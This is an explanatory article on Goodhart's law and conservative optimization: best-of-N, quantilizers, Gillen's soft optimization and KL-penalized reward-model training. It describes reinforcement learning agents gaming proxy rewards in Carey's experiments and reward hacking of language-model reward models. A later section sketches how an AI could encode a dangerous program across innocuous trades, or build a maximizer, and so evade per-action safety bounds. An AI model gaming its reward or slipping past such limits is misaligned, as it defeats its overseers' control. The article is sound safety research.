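# Conservative and uncertainty-aware optimization as a response to proxy failure

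## How a proxy fails, and two ways to respond

Conservative and uncertainty-aware optimization is a family of methods for pursuing a goal through a proxy, an imperfect measure of that goal. Maximizing a proxy often leads to options that score well but are worth little. These methods limit how strongly the proxy is optimized, with stricter limits when there is less reason to trust it. Much of the recent interest comes from AI, where developers train language models to score well with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human judgements to grade outputs.

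The underlying problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia article on the problem in AI, gives the example of IBM once paying its programmers by the line of code. Under such a scheme, the number of lines tracks productivity even less well than before.

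The true target, V, is what the designer wants but cannot compute or measure directly. The proxy, U, is the measurable stand-in that the procedure optimizes instead. The error on a given option is X = U − V. Suppose a visitor to a city chooses restaurants by their average star rating on a website. U is that rating, and V is the rating the visitor would give after the meal. If a restaurant has 4.8 stars and the visitor would give it 4.1, the error is 0.7.

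Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure selects for high proxy scores. The simplest way to vary it is best-of-N, which draws N options from a reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The reference policy is a trusted baseline distribution of behaviour. For the visitor, this might be the places where locals eat on an ordinary evening; for a language model, it is usually human writing or the model's own behaviour before training against a reward model. With N = 1, best-of-N reproduces the reference policy, and as N grows, it approaches maximizing the proxy score over everything the reference policy can produce.

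### Selection inflates error

If a hundred options are all worth the same, V = 0, and the errors in their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, then no single score is biased. But best-of-100 keeps the option with the largest error, which averages 2.51 according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Error alone therefore makes the winner look about two and a half standard deviations better than it is, on average.

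*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces examples from that paper in which the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three equal options and 1.54 with ten. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options, reaching only about 6.4 standard deviations with ten billion.

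The effect does not need normal errors, or options of equal value. Let a be the option with the highest score and b the option that is really best. Then

U(a) − V(a) ≥ U(a) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The left-hand inequality holds because V(b) is at least as large as V(a), and the right-hand one holds because U(a) is at least as large as U(b). Since b was not picked for its score, the last difference averages zero if the scores are unbiased. The chosen option's error therefore averages zero or more.

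The expected disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate depends on how far apart the options' true values are. Smith and Winkler gave three options the true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, with estimation errors of standard deviation one. The expected disappointment falls from 0.85 when Δ is zero to 0.54 when Δ is one, 0.21 when it is two and 0.07 when it is three. Over the same range, the chance of picking the best option rises from a third to 98%. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original article gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for Δ = 1 because of a simulation error.

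If the errors are normal with the same spread for every option, and nothing else distinguishes the options in advance, the option with the highest score is still the best bet. The visitor who goes to the top-rated restaurant merely expects too much of it. Unequal spreads are more dangerous because they can also lead to a bad choice. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others lose $20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the losing actions has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Someone who knew the two spreads could avoid most of the damage by discounting the noisier estimates, which is the idea behind Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction.

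### When the relation itself changes

The selection effect is one of four ways a proxy can fail in Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give simple models of each in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and call the selection effect regressional Goodhart. The proxy U equals the goal V plus noise X, so an option with a high U probably has both a high V and a high X. Height is a fair proxy for basketball ability, but the best player in Garrabrant's example is six foot three, and a random seven-footer would probably play worse.

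In extremal Goodhart, by contrast, a proxy fails because its usual relation to the target breaks down at extreme values, even when the proxy is measured accurately. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood eight foot eleven because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The relation between height and ability that holds among ordinary people did not hold at his height.

Garrabrant gives a small model of this failure. U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, but only points inside a disk around the origin are feasible. If the correlation is 0.8 and the disk has radius 4, the draw with the highest U out of a few hundred has a U of nearly 3 and a V of about 2, so selecting on U works well. But the disk keeps V below 1.94 at U = 3.5 and below 0.89 at U = 3.9, and V is exactly zero at the highest possible U, which is 4. The correlation in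 the sample is real, but it doesn't predict V at the points that a long enough search finds.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal kind of failure into two types. In model insufficiency, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the proxy captures a simplified version of it, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that is nearly straight over the observed range. Selecting on the proxy then leads to regions where the neglected terms matter. In a change of regime, the process that generates the data is different in the new region. For example, wind speed varies with height differently below and above the top of the atmospheric boundary layer, so a model that is correct for the lower air is wrong for the upper air. A better fit to the old observations might correct the first type of failure but would not correct the second.

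Reward models are exposed to both. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization shifts a language model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. A second measurement is the standard remedy for random noise, but it may not reveal this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) considers an analyst who chooses a policy with one predictive model and evaluates it with another, trained on separate data. If the evaluating model is biased, the evaluation is still biased, and the two models will agree wherever they make the same error.

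In the disk, more selection on U eventually lowers V, whereas under well-behaved noise it still raises V, but by less than expected. Garrabrant calls the selection effect, or regressional Goodhart, by far the most benign of the four kinds, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* denies that it is an instance of Goodhart's law at all. However, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) recounts that when extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme true values, further selection becomes useless, and in some settings harmful.

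The remaining two kinds are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own goals games the proxy, like a restaurant owner who buys reviews. An adversary can also exploit extremal failure, since it is easier to tamper with a few options that have extreme scores than with all of them.

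### Optimizing less, or finding a better target

One response is to keep the proxy and weaken the optimization. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a toy example to show why this can work. A language model answers a prompt in one of three ways. A good answer (true value 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) each have a probability of 49%, and a bad one (0.4) has a probability of 2%. The proxy mixes the true value with an irrelevant score that is very high for the bad answer. As a result, the proxy ranks the bad answer first, the good one second and the mediocre one third. Applying best-of-N to these numbers gives the following.

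| N | Chance that the bad answer wins | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Selecting from a few draws helps because the proxy correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one. After that, extra draws mostly raise the chance that the bad answer appears. At N = 20, the whole gain is gone. Experimenters have measured curves with the same rise and fall for real reward models.

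*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers a more general argument for restraint. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves, under a fairly weak condition, that for any positive amount of such information there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The law establishes only that such a proxy exists, so anyone using a particular proxy still has to find out how much constraint is enough.

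The other response is to look for a target that survives optimization, as John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* He begins with a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded it for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones, and when they switched to weight, it made lumps of steel. Wentworth argues that some measures don't fail this way, though many people conclude that all of them do. His counterexample comes from security engineering. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If they ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever adversary can still extract information from more complicated statistical patterns. If they instead ensure zero mutual information, which covers every kind of statistical dependence, there is nothing to extract, however hard the adversary tries. Wentworth calls such a formulation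 a "True Name", and he wants alignment researchers to find the true names of concepts like goals and optimization, and perhaps of human values or something that points to them.

One might reply that no finite set of measurements can show mutual information to be exactly zero. That is true, but Wentworth does not need exactness. In his view Goodhart's law is a failure of generalization, and a short calculation shows why mere approximation is harmless. Suppose U is within ε of V on every option. Let a be the option with the highest U, and b the one with the highest V. Then

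V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

If a proxy is always within ε of the true value, the option that scores highest on the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best option. For example, if every restaurant rating in a city were within 0.2 stars of a visitor's own opinion, the top-rated restaurant would be at most 0.4 stars worse than the best one, whether the visitor compared ten restaurants or ten thousand.

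The argument requires the error bound ε to hold for every option. Normal noise has no such bound, so the largest error in the earlier example kept growing with the number of options. More often, a designer has established a small ε only on the validated region, the options on which somebody has checked the proxy against the true target or a good substitute. Similarly, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that a policy learned from data by optimizing against a model can have a predicted value far above its true value, even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

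The search for true names has the right aim, but nobody has one for most of what people want. Wentworth grants that finding them is a rare skill, and that markets and reputation solved the nail problem long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. He doubts that alignment researchers will find a solution by luck.

### Pressure that depends on trust

The 2ε argument is still useful when the bound holds only in some regions. If the error is at most 0.1 throughout the validated region, a search that stays inside it ends within 0.2 of the best option there, but misses any better options outside. A limit on how far behaviour may move from the validated region or from the reference policy is called a trust region, and the designer can widen it as more checks come in.

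The combined response sets optimization pressure according to confidence in the target. The procedure optimizes hard where there is good evidence that U tracks V and gently where the evidence is thin, and each improvement in the target allows some additional pressure. The three-answer example shows why a fixed limit is not enough, because the best N depends on how often the reference policy produces the bad answer. With the other two answers equally likely, the best N is 4 when the bad answer has a probability of 2%, 11 when it has a probability of 0.02%, and 1 when it has a probability of 20%, since even choosing between two draws would then lower the average true value. The proxy ranks the three answers in the same order in all three cases.

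A designer rarely knows that frequency, so every method of this kind relies on an assumption about where the proxy's errors are. Best-of-4 is sensible if the reference policy rarely produces options that the proxy badly overrates. Staying inside the validated region makes sense if the large errors lie outside it. A method that is more cautious where its estimated uncertainty is high assumes that the errors are there too, and Arbital warns that a wide enough search would then favour options whose uncertainty is underestimated.

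## Quantilizers: setting the amount of optimization from a bound on average error

A quantilizer limits optimization without assuming anything about where the proxy's errors lie. Its designer needs only a bound on the average error under the reference policy, and the guarantee holds even if all the errors fall on the highest-scoring options. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit.

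A quantilizer ranks the options by U. It goes down the ranking until it has collected a fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and discards everything below. It then picks at random from what is left, keeping the options' relative probabilities. Suppose locals spend 5% of their evenings out at a restaurant rated 4.8, 15% at one rated 4.6, 30% at one rated 4.3 and 50% at one rated 4.0. A visitor who quantilizes with q = 0.2 keeps the top two, and goes to the 4.8 restaurant with probability 25% and to the 4.6 restaurant with probability 75%. With q = 0.1, the visitor counts only 5 of the 4.6 restaurant's 15 percentage points, and so goes to each of the two with probability 50%.

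At q = 1, the visitor copies the locals. As q approaches zero, the visitor goes to the highest-rated restaurant that any local visits, but never to one that no local visits, however high its rating.

### The cost bound

Let γ(a) be the probability of option a under the reference policy, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps a share q of the reference probability and scales it up to one, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before: Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Nobody has to know what it is. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

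Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives a bound of 10 times the reference policy's cost for choosing from the top 10% of actions, and 100 times for choosing from the top 1%. If locals get food poisoning on one evening in 10,000, a visitor with q = 0.1 gets it on at most one evening in 1,000, even if the website gives its best ratings to the dirtiest kitchens.

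A quantilizer also achieves the highest average U of any procedure whose expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the reference policy's, whatever the cost function is. To meet this guarantee, a procedure can't give any option a probability above γ(a)/q, because it would then exceed the bound for the cost function that is zero everywhere except at that option. The way to get the highest average U within these limits is to give the top-ranked option its maximum probability, then the next one, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. In the discussion of *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, an introduction for beginners, one contributor calls this theorem the important part of the work. The theorem identifies the best procedure for someone who knows nothing about the cost except its average under the reference policy, which goes beyond the common advice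 to stay near a safe policy.

The same contributor recommends best-of-N as a simpler substitute that is almost as good. It obeys the same bound with q = 1/N, because the chance that a given option appears among N draws is at most N times its chance in one draw. It achieves a somewhat lower U. If U is uniform on [0, 1], the best of ten draws averages 0.91, compared with 0.95 for a random option from the top tenth.

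### Choosing q

The cost bound becomes a rule for setting q once the designer treats the proxy's error as the cost. Suppose the mean absolute error under the reference policy is at most ε. Then the mean absolute error under the quantilizer is at most ε/q, and since V = U − X,

mean V ≥ mean U − ε/q,

where both means are taken over the quantilizer's choices. A smaller q raises the mean of U but also raises the possible loss. If U is uniform on [0, 1] under the reference policy, the top fraction q has a mean of 1 − q/2, so the designer should maximize 1 − q/2 − ε/q. Setting the derivative, −1/2 + ε/q², to zero gives q = √(2ε), and the guaranteed value is 1 − √(2ε). With ε = 0.02, the options look like this.

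| q | Mean U | Largest possible average loss | Guaranteed mean V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

In this example, choosing a q that is half the best value lowers the guarantee as much as choosing one that is double. However, too much caution can lower it only until q = 1, where the designer still has the reference policy, while the guarantee falls without limit as q approaches zero.

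A more accurate proxy justifies more optimization. If ε falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the best q falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the guaranteed value rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Halving the shortfall therefore requires cutting ε to a quarter. If the error were at most 0.02 on every option, the top-scoring option would be worth at least 0.98. When only the average error is known to be at most 0.02, the guarantee drops to 0.8 because the designer doesn't know where the errors are.

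The best q depends on the distribution of U, but the same principle determines it. Lowering the cut-off admits options with lower scores but reduces the possible loss, so it is worthwhile as long as the next option's score exceeds the current guaranteed value. At the best q, the guaranteed value therefore equals the score of the lowest-scoring option kept, as in the uniform case, where both are 0.8. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution and ε is 0.02, the best q is about 0.05 and the guaranteed value is about 1.66 standard deviations above the mean. If all the scores are nearly equal, selection gains little and the best choice is q = 1, which means copying the reference policy.

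All of this requires a trustworthy ε, but an estimate made by checking a sample of options against V can be badly misleading. Suppose the proxy is exact on 999 options in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by 20. The average error is 0.02, but a designer who checks 100 random options will miss the bad one about nine times in ten and conclude that the proxy is perfect.

The errors must also stay the same after the designer measures them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, points out that adversaries have no reason to start manipulating a proxy until testing is over. A low ε measured this year offers little protection if restaurant owners start buying reviews next year.

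### Gillen's soft optimization

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* assumes the agent has more information than a single score for each option. The agent has a fixed probability distribution φ over possible utility functions, perhaps learned from examples of tasks that people have labelled. For any policy π, φ gives a probability density over the policy's possible values. The agent also has a generalization bound, a limit on the average loss of a learned model on new data from the same source as its training data. The loss here is −log φ(V(π)), which is small when φ gives the true value a high density and large when it gives it a low one. The average of this loss under the reference policy is at most k.

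Gillen then repeats Taylor's argument. Taylor's bound needs a quantity that is never negative, but a log density can have either sign, so Gillen adds M, the highest log density that φ reaches, to −log φ(V(π)). If the agent makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, the average of M − log φ(V(π)) under its new distribution is at most (k + M)/q. For each candidate distribution over policies, the utility functions that satisfy this inequality are the ones that could still be the true one. The agent chooses the distribution whose average value is highest under the worst utility function in that distribution's set. As k gets smaller, the sets shrink and the agent optimizes harder.

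Gillen notes that Taylor had already solved a simpler version of the problem. If the designer knows the average distance between U and V, the solution is always a quantilizer. With a bound on log density, the solution sometimes also excludes the policies ranked highest by U. The solutions differ because the two bounds limit the worst-case V differently. Under a bound on average distance, lowering V by one unit uses up the same amount of the bound at every policy of equal probability, so a policy with a higher U is always at least as good a choice. Under a bound on log density, a large drop in V uses up little of the bound wherever φ is spread out. As a simplified illustration, suppose the bound allows every true value to lie up to two standard deviations below its estimate. A policy with an estimate of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05 is then worth at least 0.80, and one with an estimate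 of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.30 is worth at least 0.40. A quantilizer ranks the second policy first, but Gillen's method may exclude it.

The result is still closer to a quantilizer than it looks. A commenter on the post worked out that the solution is always a scaled-up part of the reference distribution, because otherwise the agent could shift probability from worse policies to better ones without changing q. Gillen agreed and described the method as quantilizing by a lower bound on value, though the lower bound itself depends on the distribution chosen.

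*Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* gives another argument for cutting off the top. If the designer knows the distribution of true values and the distribution of independent noise in the scores, they don't need to assume a worst case. They can calculate which percentile has the highest expected value and take that option, without any randomness. But the answer can be quite sensitive to small mistakes about the noise, which is usually what designers know least about.

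Generalization bounds have the advantage of being measurable, for example on held-out labelled data, but theoretical ones tend to be loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier whose estimated true error is 1.8%. With a similar gap in the uniform example, where the real ε is 0.005 but the designer can only prove 0.045, the best q would be 0.3 instead of 0.1 and the guaranteed value 0.7 instead of 0.9. The constant M adds further slack whenever φ is confident. Gillen's demonstrations are toy problems with an invented bound, and he was still looking for an efficient way to compute the policy.

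Another commenter objected that nearly any sensible way of restraining an optimizer, including penalties on distance from a reference policy, is optimal for some worst-case problem. A proof of optimality is therefore weak support for a method until someone shows that the worst-case problem is the right one. Gillen replied that his version uses a bound that has an intuitive meaning and that designers can determine without guessing. This is a fair defence where such a bound exists, but, as he acknowledges, it does not cover situations that have zero probability under the training distribution or outcomes that humans cannot evaluate.

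### When underestimates hide overestimates

The ε/q rule used the average size of the errors, so an underestimate on one option could not cancel an overestimate on another. But a designer may know only, from human demonstrations, that people's choices are about as good on average as the proxy indicates. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Ryan Carey (2019) asks which strategies still have a guarantee when the average of U − V under the demonstrations is at most k, where positive and negative errors can cancel.

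Suppose first that the proxy may overrate options without limit but never underrates one by more than c. A quantilizer then has the best guarantee available, and its value is

mean U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

With c = 0, this is the earlier bound with k in place of ε. A positive c weakens the bound, because many small underestimates in the rest of the distribution can offset large overestimates at the top. In the uniform example with k = 0.02, raising c from 0 to 0.06 increases the best q from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the guaranteed value from 0.8 to 0.66.

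If instead overestimates cannot exceed c and underestimates have no limit, a maximizer is guaranteed at least the highest U minus c, and an imitator at least the reference policy's mean U minus k. Carey proves that no strategy has a better guarantee than the higher of these two figures. If c is 0.3 in the uniform example, the maximizer is guaranteed 0.7, and a quantilizer with q = 0.2 only 0.6. If c is 0.6, the quantilizer's guarantee falls to 0.3, which is lower than both the maximizer's 0.4 and the imitator's 0.48.

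When neither overestimates nor underestimates have a limit, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. Every other strategy picks some option more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. A huge overestimate of the first option and a huge underestimate of the second can cancel out in the demonstrations but still make the strategy perform terribly.

Ordinary human behaviour may not be harmless in the required sense. MIRI lists, among the cases that quantilizers handle badly, reference policies whose ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Perhaps most human actions do a great deal of good or harm through long chains of consequences, and the two roughly balance. A quantilizer could then keep much of the harm and lose the good that offset it. Measuring the average overestimate separately would restore the ε/q rule in theory, but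 the overestimate would be so large in this case that the rule would allow hardly any optimization.

### Experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games in which the proxy differs from the true reward. In Mountain Car-RR, a car in a valley must reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper-RR, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball-RR, the proxy is the game's score, but the designer doesn't want the player to earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers so that it bounces there forever.

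To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked recorded games by the proxy, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. The recordings numbered 901 for Mountain Car-RR, 3,835 for Hopper-RR and 380 for Video Pinball-RR. Carey compared the quantilizer with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy by trial and error. The reinforcement learning agents all gamed their proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never headed for the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

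The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three games. In Hopper-RR, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games, even in Video Pinball-RR, the only game that met the theorem's conditions, since the designer's hidden preference could only subtract from the score.

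Carey mentions two reasons why practice may fall short of the theory. The quantilizer is given only samples from the reference policy, and the trained network only approximates the policy that the theorem describes. Sample size probably matters too, since the top 1% of the Hopper-RR recordings is about 38 games and the top 1% of the pinball recordings is only about four. Hopper-RR also had a proxy that worked well within the demonstrations, because human players whose robots leaned forward tended to do better. A quantilizer can beat a maximizer if the proxy fails at the extreme, but to beat an imitator it also needs the proxy to pick out the better demonstrations, which a bound on the error does not ensure.

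An earlier test shows how much a quantilizer's performance depends on the number of good options. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues put agents, including quantilizers, on a grid with one, two or four tiles worth 0.9 each. Another tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An agent that settled on the highest displayed reward would earn zero. An agent that split its time equally among all tiles displaying at least 0.9 would average 0.72 with four good tiles but only 0.45 with one.

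### The choice of reference

A quantilizer inherits the flaws of its reference policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small worked example in which the base policy has an average true reward of 0.31. One of the two proxies badly overrates an output that can be reached with only a small departure from that policy. An optimizer with a strict limit on how far it may depart from the base still finds the output, and ends with a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that pick the highest-scoring answer among those that pass a learned safety filter. Limiting how far selection can concentrate on rare answers caps the damage from unsafe answers that pass the filter, however many answers the model draws, but it cannot correct the filter's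 mistakes.

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker objected to quantilizing by asking which reference policy and which q a designer should use. Gillen answers that the reference should be an imitation of human behaviour, or at least a set of policies whose outcomes people can evaluate, and that uncertainty about the utility function then determines q. He concedes that a uniform distribution over all possible plans would be a poor choice. Useful plans are so rare in it that finding one takes intense optimization, which only an extremely tight bound could justify.

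Human behaviour is a safer reference, but it limits what a quantilizer can achieve. One commenter in the discussion of cutting off the top points out that an AI can't do something as unlikely as curing cancer if it is restricted to likely actions. If the reference policy produces a working cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to choose it reliably, even with a perfect score for cures. The bound on expected harm is then a billion times the reference policy's expected harm. *Embedded Agency* says the method makes a class of actions safe without trusting any individual action in it, but "leaves a lot to be desired".

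Users will also be tempted to keep lowering q, since each small step brings a gain and seems harmless. Gillen hopes that a q derived from a bound will be harder to tamper with than one picked by hand. He accepts that people will still be tempted to bypass it because it reduces capability.

### Is a quantilizer a maximizer in disguise?

Another objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer that may only use short strategies. Suppose the options are computer programs, and the reference policy gives an n-bit program a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. The best program of up to n bits then has a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must choose that program or something that scores at least as well. Conversely, a short program can generate a long list of pseudo-random draws from the reference policy. About 2ⁿ draws are usually enough to include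 one from the top 2⁻ⁿ, and specifying its place in the list takes about n bits. The two agents can therefore reach about the same score. On this view, if a short output is not enough to make a superintelligent maximizer safe, quantilizing is not enough either.

But the equivalence covers only scores. The limited maximizer may choose a harmful short program with certainty, however rarely the reference policy would, while a quantilizer chooses it with at most 1/q times the reference probability. The objection succeeds when the reference policy ranges over arbitrary programs, because a harmful short program is then common enough for a quantilizer with a small q to select. The objection is much weaker for a moderate q and a human reference policy. At q = 0.001, the equivalent limit is about ten bits, which leaves little room for an elaborate plan, compared with about forty bits at q = 10⁻¹².

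### Repeated actions and successors

The guarantee applies to one choice, and it weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes many choices separately. Suppose an agent plays two games, in each of which it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the reference policy is uniform. With q = 1/8 in each game, both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. The reference policy produces such a pair only once in 64 tries, so any harm from these pairs becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent instead quantilizes over pairs of numbers, it picks a random pair whose sum is at least 1.5, and the factor stays at 8. Quantilizing over pairs is safer but earns 1.67 on average, compared with 1.88 for separate choices. With a hundred separate choices, each from the top 1%, the factor would be 100 to the power of 100.

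One solution is to assume that the harms from separate choices add up, so that the factor of 1/q still holds for the total, but this assumption can fail badly. For example, an AI might buy or sell one share every minute, with a coin toss as its reference policy, while another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million minutes, the other computer runs the record as a program. The AI could choose trades that encode a dangerous program without making any single trade more than twice as likely as the coin does. The harm comes entirely from the sequence, which the coin would almost never produce.

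The safer option is to quantilize whole policies, which takes more computation. Gillen suggests that the agent work out the distribution over complete plans, then sample one action at a time, each conditional on the ones before it. A commenter doubted that complicated plans would often split up so neatly. Gillen expected approximate splits to be enough, with some correction by rejecting unsuitable samples, but had not yet worked on the question.

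The last objection is that an agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would surely deliver one. MIRI replies that building a maximizer is a good way to reach a threshold but not a good way to quantilize. If people would build one in only one case in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so in at most one case in 10,000. Like every other guarantee here, this protection depends on the reference policy and on q, and it weakens if building powerful optimizers becomes common. Gillen grants that a quantilizer that modifies itself or builds a successor might still produce a maximizer. His best guess at a remedy is to also penalize policies that gain much more power than the quantilizer would be expected to gain.

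## Staying close to a trusted policy: KL penalties and the tails of the error

A quantilizer caps the factor by which any one option can become more likely. Developers of language models have mostly limited an average instead. They train the model to score well with a reward model, and they subtract a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from the reference policy. The standard measure of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

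KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where π₀ is the reference policy and π the new one. For each option, the formula takes the logarithm of the factor by which the option has become more likely. It then averages these logarithms over the new policy's choices. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose locals spend 90% of their evenings out at an old restaurant and 10% at a new one. A visitor who splits evenings equally is five times as likely as a local to choose the new restaurant and 5/9 as likely to choose the old one, so the divergence is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln(5/9) = 0.51 nats. For a visitor who always goes to the new one, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If a visitor has any chance of going to a place that no local visits, the divergence is infinite. Swapping the locals and the first visitor in the formula gives 0.37 nats, so the order of the two policies matters.

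A quantilizer with q = 0.1 also has a divergence of 2.3 nats, because it makes every option it keeps ten times as likely. But limiting the divergence to 2.3 nats does not limit the increase in each option's probability to a factor of ten. If an option has a reference probability of one in ten million, a policy could choose it 10% of the time, a millionfold increase, with a divergence of only 1.3 nats.

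### How β sets the pressure

The designer picks a coefficient β and trains the policy to maximize

mean U − β KL(π‖π₀).

The solution is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the score:

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(U(a)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(U(a)/β) over all options, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for U(a) and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique solution.

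*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes β as setting how heavily movement away from the reference is penalized. If one option scores a point higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing it over the other by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. If a designer instead fixes a maximum divergence and maximizes U within it, the solution has the same form, and the limit determines β.

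The earlier example of a language model with three possible answers shows the effect. Suppose the proxy scores the good answer 0.8, the mediocre one 0.5 and the bad one 1.0.

| β | Chance of the bad answer | KL (nats) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 12% | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 3.9 | 0.40 |

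Designers have a reason to trust U more when the policy stays close to the reference policy. The reward model's training data usually resembles the reference policy's outputs, so its errors should be smallest on such outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as keeping the policy near the behaviour on which the reward model was accurate. But the divergence does not measure the reward model's error, so moving 0.4 nats towards a well-checked kind of answer incurs the same penalty as moving 0.4 nats towards answers that the reward model misjudges.

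### What heavy tails allow

Whether a small average departure can do serious damage depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, the product of e^(tx) and the probability of an error above x goes to infinity as x grows. Power laws have this property. Under one power law, for example, doubling the size of an error makes it eight times rarer, however large it already is. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, and large ones become rare much faster.

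Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average score above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. They construct such a policy by making extreme outcomes slightly more likely. Raising the chance of an error above t to c/t adds at least about c to the average error, because each such error is larger than t. The divergence is at most about c/t times ln(1/p), where p is the original chance of an error above t. If the error is heavy-tailed, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the error is normal, ln(1/p) grows like t²/2, so the divergence grows with t.

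Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and the policy raises it to 10/t. The average error then rises by about 15 in every row below. The last column gives the square root of twice the divergence, which is the most the average of V could rise at the same divergence if V has a standard normal distribution under the reference policy.

| t | Original chance of a larger error | New chance | KL (nats) | Largest rise in mean V |
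|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

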